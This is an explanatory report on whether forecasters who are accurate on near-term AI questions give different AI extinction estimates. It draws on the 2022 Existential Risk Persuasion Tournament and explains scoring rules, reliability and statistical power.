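# Do forecasters who are accurate on near-term AI questions give different estimates of AI extinction risk?

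## The question and the people whose forecasts bear on it

An AI extinction estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction by a given date. Published estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody can yet check them against the outcome. One proposal for choosing among them is to see whether people who forecast well on questions that have since resolved give higher or lower estimates than everyone else. So far, no one has found a measurable difference.

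The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the largest direct test, based on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The researchers compared participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions with their views on long-run risks. The correlations (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship) were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, the questions covered renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI, so a person could score well overall without forecasting AI well. Also, with 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is consistent with a true correlation between roughly −0.15 and 0.15, so the researchers could have missed a modest link.

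### Why nobody can score an extinction estimate

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with earlier figures from other people. The philosopher Toby Ord gave 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, and another author, Fodor, gave 0.0005% for AI extinction by the same year. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had put AI extinction at 33%. Ord's question was broader than the other two, because "existential catastrophe" includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even if people survive it. But that difference can hardly explain why his estimate is 20,000 times Fodor's.

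Forecasting researchers normally settle such disputes by comparing each stated probability with what happened and seeing, over many questions, whose forecasts were closer. For extinction, this would take decades, and if it happened, nobody would be left to make the comparison. Alexander points out that humanity's survival to 2100 would also be little evidence for or against someone who said 3% or someone who said 0.4%. The first person gave survival a probability of 0.97 and the second gave it 0.996, so an observer who began with even odds on which of them was right would move only from 50% to about 50.7% in favour of the lower estimate.

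Researchers are therefore interested in short-run questions that can stand in for questions about extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions directly about extinction take too long to resolve, while questions that resolve quickly have a debatable connection to it. They propose picking clusters of early indicators, each with its own plausible link to the long-run outcome, and expect these to improve long-run forecasts "especially once we know which forecasters got the early questions right".

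Karger and his co-authors give an example with invented numbers, in which a strong AI result on a software-engineering test by 2030 raises the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 from 10% to 45%, and that in turn changes the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. The test result would be evidence about where AI is heading and also about the forecasters, since some of them will have predicted it and others will not. Anyone who uses accuracy to choose among extinction estimates is relying on this evidence about forecasters. Karger and his co-authors hope that accuracy on near-term questions carries over to long-term ones, but they don't present this as a finding. They write, "No one yet knows how fast predictive links will fade."

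### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, put the idea into practice with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. One of its aims, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was to measure how accuracy on questions resolving by 2024 relates to accuracy on questions resolving by 2030 and 2050. Participants debated 59 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and related subjects. The institute later counted 172 questions, presumably because many of them required forecasts for several dates.

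Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gave this split when it released the first accuracy results. Some earlier posts reverse these numbers. Hadshar's text, for example, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the table below it lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so more than 80 must have taken part.

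A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the XPT's superforecasters earned their records in tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme associated with Tetlock. They had forecast mainly geopolitical and economic questions over horizons of up to about two years, and nobody had tested them on questions reaching to 2050 or 2100.

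Domain experts are people the organisers chose for their knowledge of a subject. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The 80 experts were spread across several fields, so the figures for "AI experts" come from only about 30 people. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI extinction is common in that movement. The expert medians therefore reflect the views of the people who signed up, not those of AI researchers in general.

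The forecasts went through four stages. People first forecast alone, and the organisers then placed superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of discussion and revision. The institute offered financial rewards throughout, including for arguments that persuaded others. Because it could not check a forecast for 2100, it rewarded long-run answers according to how well people predicted other participants' forecasts, which is a different skill from predicting events. After four months, few people had changed their minds.

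The XPT asked about two kinds of disaster. Extinction meant that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. The extinction threshold is very demanding, and several teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Hadshar gives these medians:

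| Event caused by AI | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe is between five and six times as high. For extinction by 2030 the ratio is 200 to 1, although both estimates are so small that neither group expected it.

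The medians also don't show how much people within each group disagreed. Replying to a reader of the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a member of the institute's staff said that superforecasters' first-stage estimates for extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%. That range is much wider than the gap between the typical superforecaster and the typical expert. There is therefore plenty of variation within the groups in which to look for any relationship between accuracy and estimates of risk.

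### Groups, individuals and what accuracy can carry over

People who argue about these numbers often conflate three questions. Were the superforecasters or the AI experts more accurate? Do individuals with better accuracy scores, which summarize how close their forecasts came to the outcomes, give higher or lower extinction estimates? And does accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years make someone's estimate of extinction risk by 2100 more credible?

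In 2023, Alexander considered whether to trust the XPT's low risk estimates. He noted a leak that put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million, while the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had been $35 million. He thought the experts also did better than the superforecasters on when an AI would pass a Turing test. He concluded that such misses should move the superforecasters' risk estimates only a little. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the superforecasters who expected expensive training runs were also the ones who worried about extinction.

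An invented example with six forecasters illustrates the difference. Each forecaster has one estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 and two alternative scores for accuracy on near-term AI questions, with higher scores being better.

| Forecaster | Group | Extinction estimate | Accuracy score, case 1 | Accuracy score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Superforecaster | 0.1% | 40 | 60 |
| B | Superforecaster | 0.4% | 50 | 50 |
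| C | Superforecaster | 1.6% | 60 | 40 |
| D | AI expert | 0.75% | 40 | 80 |
| E | AI expert | 3% | 50 | 70 |
| F | AI expert | 12% | 60 | 60 |

In case 1 both groups average 50, but C and F, the most accurate people in their groups, give estimates 16 times as high as A and D, the least accurate. Comparing only the groups would miss this link between accuracy and risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a similar overall parity between superforecasters and experts in the real tournament. That parity is not evidence for or against such a link among individuals.

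In case 2, the more accurate people within each group give lower estimates. But the experts have a higher average score than the superforecasters (70 against 50) and also give higher estimates, so a comparison of the groups seems to favour the higher estimates. These two patterns almost cancel, so the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the estimate across all six people is only about 0.04. To learn about individuals, a researcher has to compare each person's score with that person's own estimate and also check the pattern within each group.

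Even a strong link between individuals' near-term accuracy and their extinction estimates would not show whether that accuracy carries over to extinction. Anyone who defers to superforecasters on AI in 2100 already assumes that skill at two-year geopolitical questions carries over to a different subject and a much longer horizon. Choosing people who accurately predicted AI benchmark scores only partly addresses the change of subject, because a good record on benchmarks is relevant mainly to when advanced AI will arrive. The XPT's teams disagreed about whether it would arrive in time to matter, but also about whether it would have the means or any incentive to kill nearly everyone, how suddenly it would emerge, whether it would be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and whether humans would hand it power.

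A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much that matters. The organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or something equally transformative. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than in the table of medians because only some participants answered the survey.) The gap between the groups therefore narrowed from a factor of about nine to six when both assumed the same technical progress. The comparison is rough because the survey described extinction less precisely than the tournament had, but most of the disagreement was evidently about what advanced AI would do rather than whether it would come.

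Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the XPT participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. If people who disagree about 2100 expect much the same of the next few years, their scores on resolved questions will do little to separate them. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. One side put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. By their own estimates, they could expect the answer to the best question they found to close only about one percentage point of that gap.

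## Measuring one person's accuracy on AI questions

To compare accuracy with extinction estimates, a researcher first has to turn each person's forecasts into a single accuracy score. This requires choosing a scoring rule, adjusting for question difficulty, and deciding how to treat people who skipped questions or answered later than others. These choices can change who looks accurate. Even a carefully built score from one AI survey probably reflects luck more than skill, so a real link between accuracy and extinction estimates is hard to detect.

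### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the two:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this version to compare AI systems' forecasts with people's. Other researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so Brier scores from different studies are not always on the same scale.

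The main alternative is the logarithmic score, often written as a loss:

log loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the person gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast again scores 0, but the loss has no upper limit and is infinite if the person gave 0% to an event that then happened. The forecasting platform Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, according to its *Scores FAQ*, so the loss on one forecast there cannot exceed about 6.9.

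Both rules are proper, which means that people get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. Metaculus gives an example of a reasonable-looking rule that isn't proper, which awards people the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who knows that a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six would average 0.72 points by saying 17% and 0.80 by saying 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

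A short calculation shows why the Brier score is proper. If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when f equals p. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so it is the same for every forecaster, however skilled.

Suppose that Ana gives an event a 2% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Their scores are as follows, with lower numbers better:

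| Rule and outcome | Ana (2%) | Ben (10%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, event happens | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Log loss, event happens | 3.91 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Brier score, event does not happen | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Log loss, event does not happen | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

If the event happens, Ben does better under both rules, but the rules differ in how much weight they give that gap relative to the rest of a person's record. Suppose a second event also happens, and this time Ana gave it 70% and Ben 40%. Ana's Brier scores add up to 1.05 and Ben's to 1.17, so Ana is more accurate under the Brier rule. But her log losses add up to 4.27 and Ben's to 3.22, so the logarithmic rule reverses the ranking.

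The choice between the Brier score and log loss matters especially for small probabilities. Suppose an event's true probability is 3% and someone says 0.4%, which are about the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 in the XPT. On average, this mistake adds 0.0007 to the person's Brier score. Saying 50% when the true probability is 53% adds 0.0009, so the two mistakes are about equally serious by the Brier score. But the first mistake adds 0.035 to log loss and the second adds 0.0018, a 19-fold difference. Metaculus gives a similar reason for preferring log scores. They are more sensitive where probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, and the platform wants to forecast consequential events in that range.

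Under log loss, however, one confident miss can dominate a short record. Ana's 2% forecast adds as much to her log loss as five or six forecasts of 50%. With only ten questions, her ranking could depend on that one event. A researcher with few questions would do well to calculate both scores and check whether the relationship with extinction estimates holds under both.

### Scoring forecasts of a number

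Many near-term AI questions are about a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark by the end of the year or the revenue of AI companies. Forecasters can answer them by giving a probability for each of several ranges. Suppose the ranges for a benchmark score are below 40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and above 80%, and the actual result is 85%. Two people gave the correct range a probability of 20%. The first put 60% on the range just below it and 10% on each of the two lowest, while the second put 60% on the lowest range and 10% on each of the two in between. Both get the same ordinary Brier score, although the first person's forecast was closer to the result.

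*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) uses an ordinal Brier score to handle this. The score splits the question into yes-or-no questions (here, whether the result was above 40%, above 60% and above 80%) and averages their Brier scores. The first person's forecasts imply probabilities of 90%, 80% and 20%, for an average score of 0.23. The other person's imply 40%, 30% and 20%, for an average of 0.50.

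Platforms that let people draw a whole probability curve can instead use the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the curve's height at the true answer. A narrow peak therefore scores well if it covers the true answer and badly if it misses. Metaculus adds a small constant height to every curve so that no one gets an extremely low score for ruling out what happened.

Some surveys ask only for a best guess, and researchers then usually measure accuracy by the distance between the guess and the outcome. Which of two guesses is closer can depend on whether that distance is a difference or a ratio. If a company's revenue turns out to be $20 billion, a guess of $10 billion is off by $10 billion and a guess of $35 billion is off by $15 billion, but the low guess is off by a factor of 2 and the high guess by a factor of only 1.75. The ratio is usually more sensible for quantities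 that tend to grow by multiplication, such as revenue or the cost of training an AI model. A single guess also doesn't show how confident the person was, so researchers can't use it to distinguish someone who was sure of a wrong answer from someone who knew they were guessing.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

Raw scores are fair only if everyone answered the same questions. Someone who answered mostly easy ones will have a low Brier score without being skilled. The usual correction is to standardise within each question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give the formula used for much of the research on superforecasters:

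standardised score = (person's score − average score on the question) ÷ standard deviation of scores on the question

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.05 on an easy question, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 0.40 on a hard question, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A score of 0.09 on the easy question is one standard deviation worse than average, while a score of 0.20 on the hard question is one standard deviation better, even though 0.20 is the worse raw score. The researcher then averages each person's standardised scores over the questions they answered.

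Standardising causes a problem when most forecasts are close to zero, because dividing by the standard deviation hides how large a miss was. If Ana and Ben are the only two forecasters, the better one always gets −1 and the other gets +1, whatever the size of the gap. Suppose the event's true probability is 10%, as Ben said, and Ana gave a lower number. Ana still gets the better score nine times out of ten, and her one large miss counts against her no more than each of Ben's small misses counts against him. The problem also occurs in a larger crowd. If most people's forecasts cluster tightly around a correct 10%, someone who says about 1% gets the best average standardised Brier score.

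People who habitually give very low probabilities might score better than they deserve on near-term AI questions, and they would also tend to give low estimates of extinction risk. The scoring method alone could then produce a correlation between accuracy and low extinction estimates.

A safer correction subtracts the other forecasters' average score without dividing. Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a person's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If the event happens, Ana gets −161 and Ben gets +161. If it doesn't, Ana gets +8.5 and Ben gets −8.5. If the true probability is 10%, Ben now scores higher on average, as he should.

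Scoring a forecaster also requires a rule for skipped questions. In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up Peer scores and gives zero for a question the person did not answer. Someone who scores +10 on each of ten questions therefore finishes ahead of someone who scores +20 on each of two, although the second person was more accurate on the questions they answered. This is reasonable for a competition that wants to encourage participation, but the total reflects effort as well as accuracy. Karger and colleagues fill gaps in an AI system's answers with a forecast of 50%, or with the crowd's forecast if the question comes from a prediction market or forecasting platform. Filling in 50% for people would penalise them heavily for skipping questions with an obvious answer.

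Another option is a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect for the person, an effect for the question and random error. The model estimates each person's skill from the questions they answered, adjusting for how difficult those questions were. It also pulls the estimates for people with few answers towards the average, since a good record on two questions is weak evidence of skill. But no such method fully corrects for people who answer only when they know something relevant, because those questions were easier for them than for everyone else.

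### Adjusting for the date of the forecast

People who forecast later usually have more information, which can matter a lot on AI questions. The survey behind AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) collected forecasts about 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, during those seven weeks, and only people who answered after the announcement could take it into account when forecasting benchmark scores.

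The simplest adjustment is to compare people only with others who answered at about the same time. Suppose the average error on a benchmark question was 20 percentage points before the announcement and 12 afterwards. An error of 15 points would then be better than average for an early respondent and worse than average for a late one.

When forecasts arrive steadily over months, the statistical model can instead include the time left until the question resolves. Himmelstein and colleagues use the logarithm of that time. In their data, average accuracy rose steadily over the twelve weeks before resolution. A smooth adjustment like this would not fit the AI survey as well, because the useful information arrived suddenly with one announcement.

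Platforms where people can revise their forecasts usually average a person's score over the life of the question. On Metaculus, a forecast stands until the person changes it, and they score zero for the days before their first forecast. This rewards people for forecasting early and for updating when news arrives. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues argue that earlier research on superforecasters did not fully account for time, and they propose a time-weighted version of the Brier score. Time weighting matters less for a survey that people fill in once. Metaculus notes that scoring a single forecast works well when everyone forecasts at the same time.

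### How much information several AI questions contain

Even a well-adjusted score partly reflects luck. Himmelstein and colleagues use the standard model from psychological testing, in which a measured score is the sum of a person's true level and an error. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between people, so a reliability of 0.4 means 40% of the variation reflects skill and 60% reflects chance. Asking more questions normally raises reliability, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

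On AI benchmark questions, much of the luck does not cancel. Results on different benchmarks depend on the same underlying progress, so in a year when AI improves faster than most people expected, anyone who is generally bullish about AI capabilities will do well on all the benchmark questions at once. If the luck on any two questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

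effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If the error on one question has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large.

If ρ is 0.7, a value assumed here for illustration, four benchmark questions provide as much information as 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.4.

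Shared luck also makes a score look more dependable than it is. A common way to estimate reliability is to check whether people who do well on some questions also do well on others. If r is the typical correlation between people's scores on two questions, the usual formula for the reliability of their average over n questions is

reliability = nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four questions whose scores correlate at 0.7 give a reliability of 0.90, which would normally be excellent. But if the correlation comes entirely from one year's pace of progress, the score reliably identifies people whose general expectations matched that year's pace. The only way to find out whether their expectations would also match the next year's is to score the same people again over a period when AI progressed at a different pace.

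Adding questions whose outcomes have different causes therefore improves the measurement much more than adding benchmarks. The 2025 AI survey had five questions about benchmarks, four about risk categories that OpenAI uses for its models, one about AI revenue and one about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, according to a respondent's post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*. The respondent's forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public prominence.

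A general expectation of fast or slow progress would not have been enough to do well on all of these. With ρ at 0.7, the five benchmark questions are together worth about 1.3 independent questions. If luck on the revenue question were unrelated to luck on the benchmarks, that question could add almost one more, which is far more than any number of extra benchmark questions could add. Metaculus similarly accounts for correlation in its tournaments, typically changing a question's weight if it finds that the question is highly correlated with others.

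### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

The best evidence on how much of a forecasting score reflects skill comes from geopolitics, where researchers have had hundreds of questions to study. Himmelstein and colleagues analysed two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a tournament organised by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its questions covered topics such as elections, disease outbreaks and the price of gold, and stayed open for two to three months on average. The forecasters in the 2018 season were volunteers. In 2019 the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and required them to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session.

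The researchers sorted the questions by resolution date, split them in half, and calculated each person's accuracy on each half using three kinds of score. The simplest standardised accuracy within each question. The second also adjusted for when people forecast. The most elaborate used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate skilled from unskilled people.

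| | 2018 season | 2019 season |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 | 547 |
| Questions in the tournament | 188 | 398 |
| Average number of questions per person | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between halves, simple score | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between halves, adjusted for timing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between halves, item response theory | 0.36 | 0.66 |

People who did well in the first half therefore tended to do well in the second, but many people's relative performance changed considerably. The correlations were probably higher in 2019 partly because each person answered more questions. All three scores start from a transformation of the Brier score that reduces the influence of large misses. On yes-or-no questions, the transformed score rewards extreme forecasts in the same way as the standardised score in the example of Ana and Ben. Some of the consistency between halves could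 therefore come from people habitually giving extreme probabilities.

The researchers also asked how many questions must resolve before a track record becomes useful. They predicted accuracy on later questions from forecasters' past accuracy, number of forecasts, background and scores on tests of reasoning and political knowledge. After 20 questions resolved, past performance contributed more to the prediction than the tests did. In 2018, though, this was mainly because people who made many forecasts were more accurate. Past accuracy became the best single predictor only after more than 40 questions had resolved.

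After 80 questions in 2018, the best model explained 57% of the lasting differences in accuracy between people, compared with 34% for the model with the simple score. In 2019, the best model explained 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200. These percentages include the effect of the tests and background information, so past accuracy alone explained less. In a stricter check, the researchers used past performance without the tests to predict accuracy on questions they had kept aside. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.28 to 0.41 in 2018 and 0.48 to 0.55 in 2019.

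Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split the questions answered by each of 515 Good Judgment Project members into two sets of about 21, and report a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy on the two sets. The correlations between people's positions on the project's leaderboard from one season to the next were only 0.37 and 0.44. These results are based on different measures, so they are not strictly comparable. But the lower figures are a better guide to whether someone who forecast AI well last year will do so again, because a new season brings new events, whereas the same luck can affect both sets when the questions come from the same period.

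Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, which is more relevant to extinction forecasts because it compares short-range with long-range forecasts. Experts whose probabilities closely matched how often events happened at short range tended to do the same at long range, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was 0.44 for the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not. Some skill therefore seems to carry over to longer horizons, at least on political questions whose answers eventually became known.

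An AI survey with 11 questions is much shorter than these tournaments, but the reliability formula can give a rough estimate of how reliable its scores would be. If people had answered 11 questions on average and nothing else had changed, the simple score's reliability would have been about 0.5 in the 2018 season and 0.3 in the 2019 season. The Good Judgment Project's reliability of 0.75 would fall to about 0.6. All these figures come from varied geopolitical questions, and the shared causes behind AI questions could make the true reliability lower. Himmelstein and colleagues say it is an open question how far their results apply to other subjects, although they suspect that past performance would be even more informative where forecasters know the subject well.

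*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour assessment that explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy on a wide variety of questions. If that result holds up, researchers could measure general forecasting ability without waiting for AI questions to resolve, but they would still not know whether a person had particular insight into AI.

### How noise hides a correlation

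When a researcher compares two noisy measurements, the correlation between them comes out smaller than the correlation between the things they measure. This shrinkage is called attenuation, and its size depends on the two reliabilities:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of accuracy score × reliability of extinction estimate)

Extinction estimates are noisy too, since the same person might say 1% one month and 3% the next. Suppose that the accuracy score has a reliability of 0.4, the extinction estimate has a reliability of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, and the true correlation between skill and extinction estimates is 0.30. All three values are assumptions, although 0.4 is within the range that the geopolitical tournaments suggest for a short survey. The researcher would then observe, on average, a correlation of only 0.30 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.17.

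Smaller correlations need many more people to detect. The standard aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level) if the link is real. The number of people required is approximately

N = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

Here r is the observed correlation, and 2.80 combines the significance level with the desired power. Detecting an observed correlation of 0.17 requires about 270 people. With perfect measurements and a correlation of 0.30, 85 would be enough. The next table varies only the reliability of the accuracy score, with the true correlation fixed at 0.30 and the reliability of the extinction estimate at 0.8.

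| Reliability of accuracy score | Expected observed correlation | Forecasters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 540 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 270 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 135 |

Under the same assumptions, a study of 169 people, the size of the XPT, would have about a 60% chance of detecting the link, and a study of 30 people, roughly the number of AI experts in that tournament, would have about a 14% chance. Measurement noise also widens the range of true correlations that fit the XPT's null result. The range is −0.15 to 0.15 if noise is ignored, and roughly −0.27 to 0.27 with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8.

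Raising the reliability of the accuracy score from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the number of participants needed by a third. The analysis of shared luck suggests that the best way to raise reliability is to ask about different aspects of AI over several years.

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may not be true for AI questions. If people who expect fast AI progress also tend to give higher extinction estimates, a year of unexpectedly fast progress will raise their accuracy scores through luck and make high estimates look like a sign of skill. A slow year would do the opposite. The observed correlation could therefore be larger than the true one or have the wrong sign, and adding more forecasters would only make the misleading result look more certain.

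## What the 2022 tournament found

By mid-2025, enough of the XPT's questions had resolved for the Forecasting Research Institute to compare participants' accuracy with their long-run risk estimates. It found no consistent difference between the estimates of more and less accurate forecasters. This makes a strong link unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one, and its accuracy score covered several subjects besides AI. On the AI questions, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, but both groups greatly underestimated progress.

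### The 38 resolved questions

The 38 resolved questions covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives separate results for four of the AI questions. Three were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

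Participants last revised their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The resolved questions therefore mostly tested forecasts made two or three years ahead, slightly further than in the superforecasters' earlier tournaments.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions, to be paid after those dates, and reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Rewards for long-run answers depended on predicting other participants' forecasts, so comparing the two sets of answers also means comparing answers given under different incentives.

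The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either one. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A high score on such questions comes largely from not expecting dramatic change. That is a real forecasting skill, but it may not help much in judging whether AI will cause an unprecedented disaster.

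Still, the questions were hard enough to distinguish good forecasters from much weaker ones. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would put the typical member of that sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. It is harder to distinguish among 169 people who are all fairly good.

### How the researchers compared individuals

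The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, so a person's score shows how far they were above or below other participants. Its summary does not name the scoring rule, so it is unclear whether the score favours people who habitually give very low probabilities, as some standardised scores do. This would matter because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The researchers ranked the participants by accuracy, divided them into quartiles of about 42 people each, and calculated each quartile's median estimates of several risks by 2100. Across individuals, the correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero. The institute concludes that accuracy on short-run questions so far gives only "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible".

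The quartile medians can show patterns that the correlations miss, because a correlation measures only whether estimates tend to rise or fall steadily with accuracy. If the best and worst forecasters both gave low extinction estimates and everyone in between gave high ones, the correlation could be zero, but the quartile medians would still show the relationship.

However, each median comes from only a quarter of the participants, so it is less precise. The researchers put a 95% bootstrap interval around each one. To do this, they repeatedly drew new samples of the same size from the people in a quartile, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recorded how much the median changed.

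The width of these intervals depends on how much participants disagree. Suppose about two-thirds of them gave extinction estimates within a factor of ten of the median, which is plausible for a tournament in which individual estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. A quartile with a median of 1% would then have a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.4%. Two quartiles' medians would have to differ by a factor of about 3.4 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

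### What a correlation near zero rules out

The institute's summary does not include the correlation for AI extinction or its confidence interval, but the number of participants indicates roughly how precise the estimate is. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the measured correlation were 0.05, which most people would still call close to zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.10 to 0.20.

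It is hard to tell from a correlation alone whether such a link would matter. The table below converts several possible correlations into differences between extinction estimates, again assuming that two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of ten of the median. The "true correlation" is the one researchers would find if they gave the same questions to an unlimited number of similar forecasters.

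| True correlation between accuracy score and logarithm of estimate | Chance of a significant result with 169 people | Most accurate quartile's median divided by least accurate quartile's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 25% | 1.8 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 2.4 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 3.2 |
| 0.30 | 98% | 5.8 |

The last column assumes a normal distribution, in which the top quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom quarter 1.27 below it, so the two quartiles are 2.54 standard deviations apart in accuracy. Multiplying this gap by the correlation gives the gap between their estimates in standard deviations. One standard deviation is a factor of ten under the assumption above, so the ratio is 10^(2.54 × correlation). With a negative correlation of the same size, the least accurate quartile would have the higher median.

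Thus, even if the most accurate forecasters typically put the risk of AI extinction at 1.2% and the least accurate put it at 0.5%, the XPT might have had only an even chance of detecting the link. That difference would matter to anyone using accuracy to choose between estimates, but it would be small compared with the total disagreement about the risk.

The null result is stronger evidence against a large difference than against a small one. The AI experts' and superforecasters' medians differed by a factor of eight. If the most and least accurate quartiles differed by that much, the correlation would be about 0.36, which a study of 169 people would almost certainly detect. If the disagreement about AI extinction were mainly between accurate and inaccurate forecasters, the XPT should have shown it, at least with this measure of accuracy.

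These calculations all use the measured score. The link with underlying skill could be stronger, because luck on 38 questions would hide part of that link. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, about 100 different questions are needed to tell forecasters apart reliably.

Some of the correlations might also use a sample smaller than 169. Only 117 superforecasters and AI experts contributed to the tournament's main medians for AI extinction. If the researchers used only those people, the correlation would have to reach 0.18 to be significant. Including experts from other fields would bring the threshold closer to 0.15.

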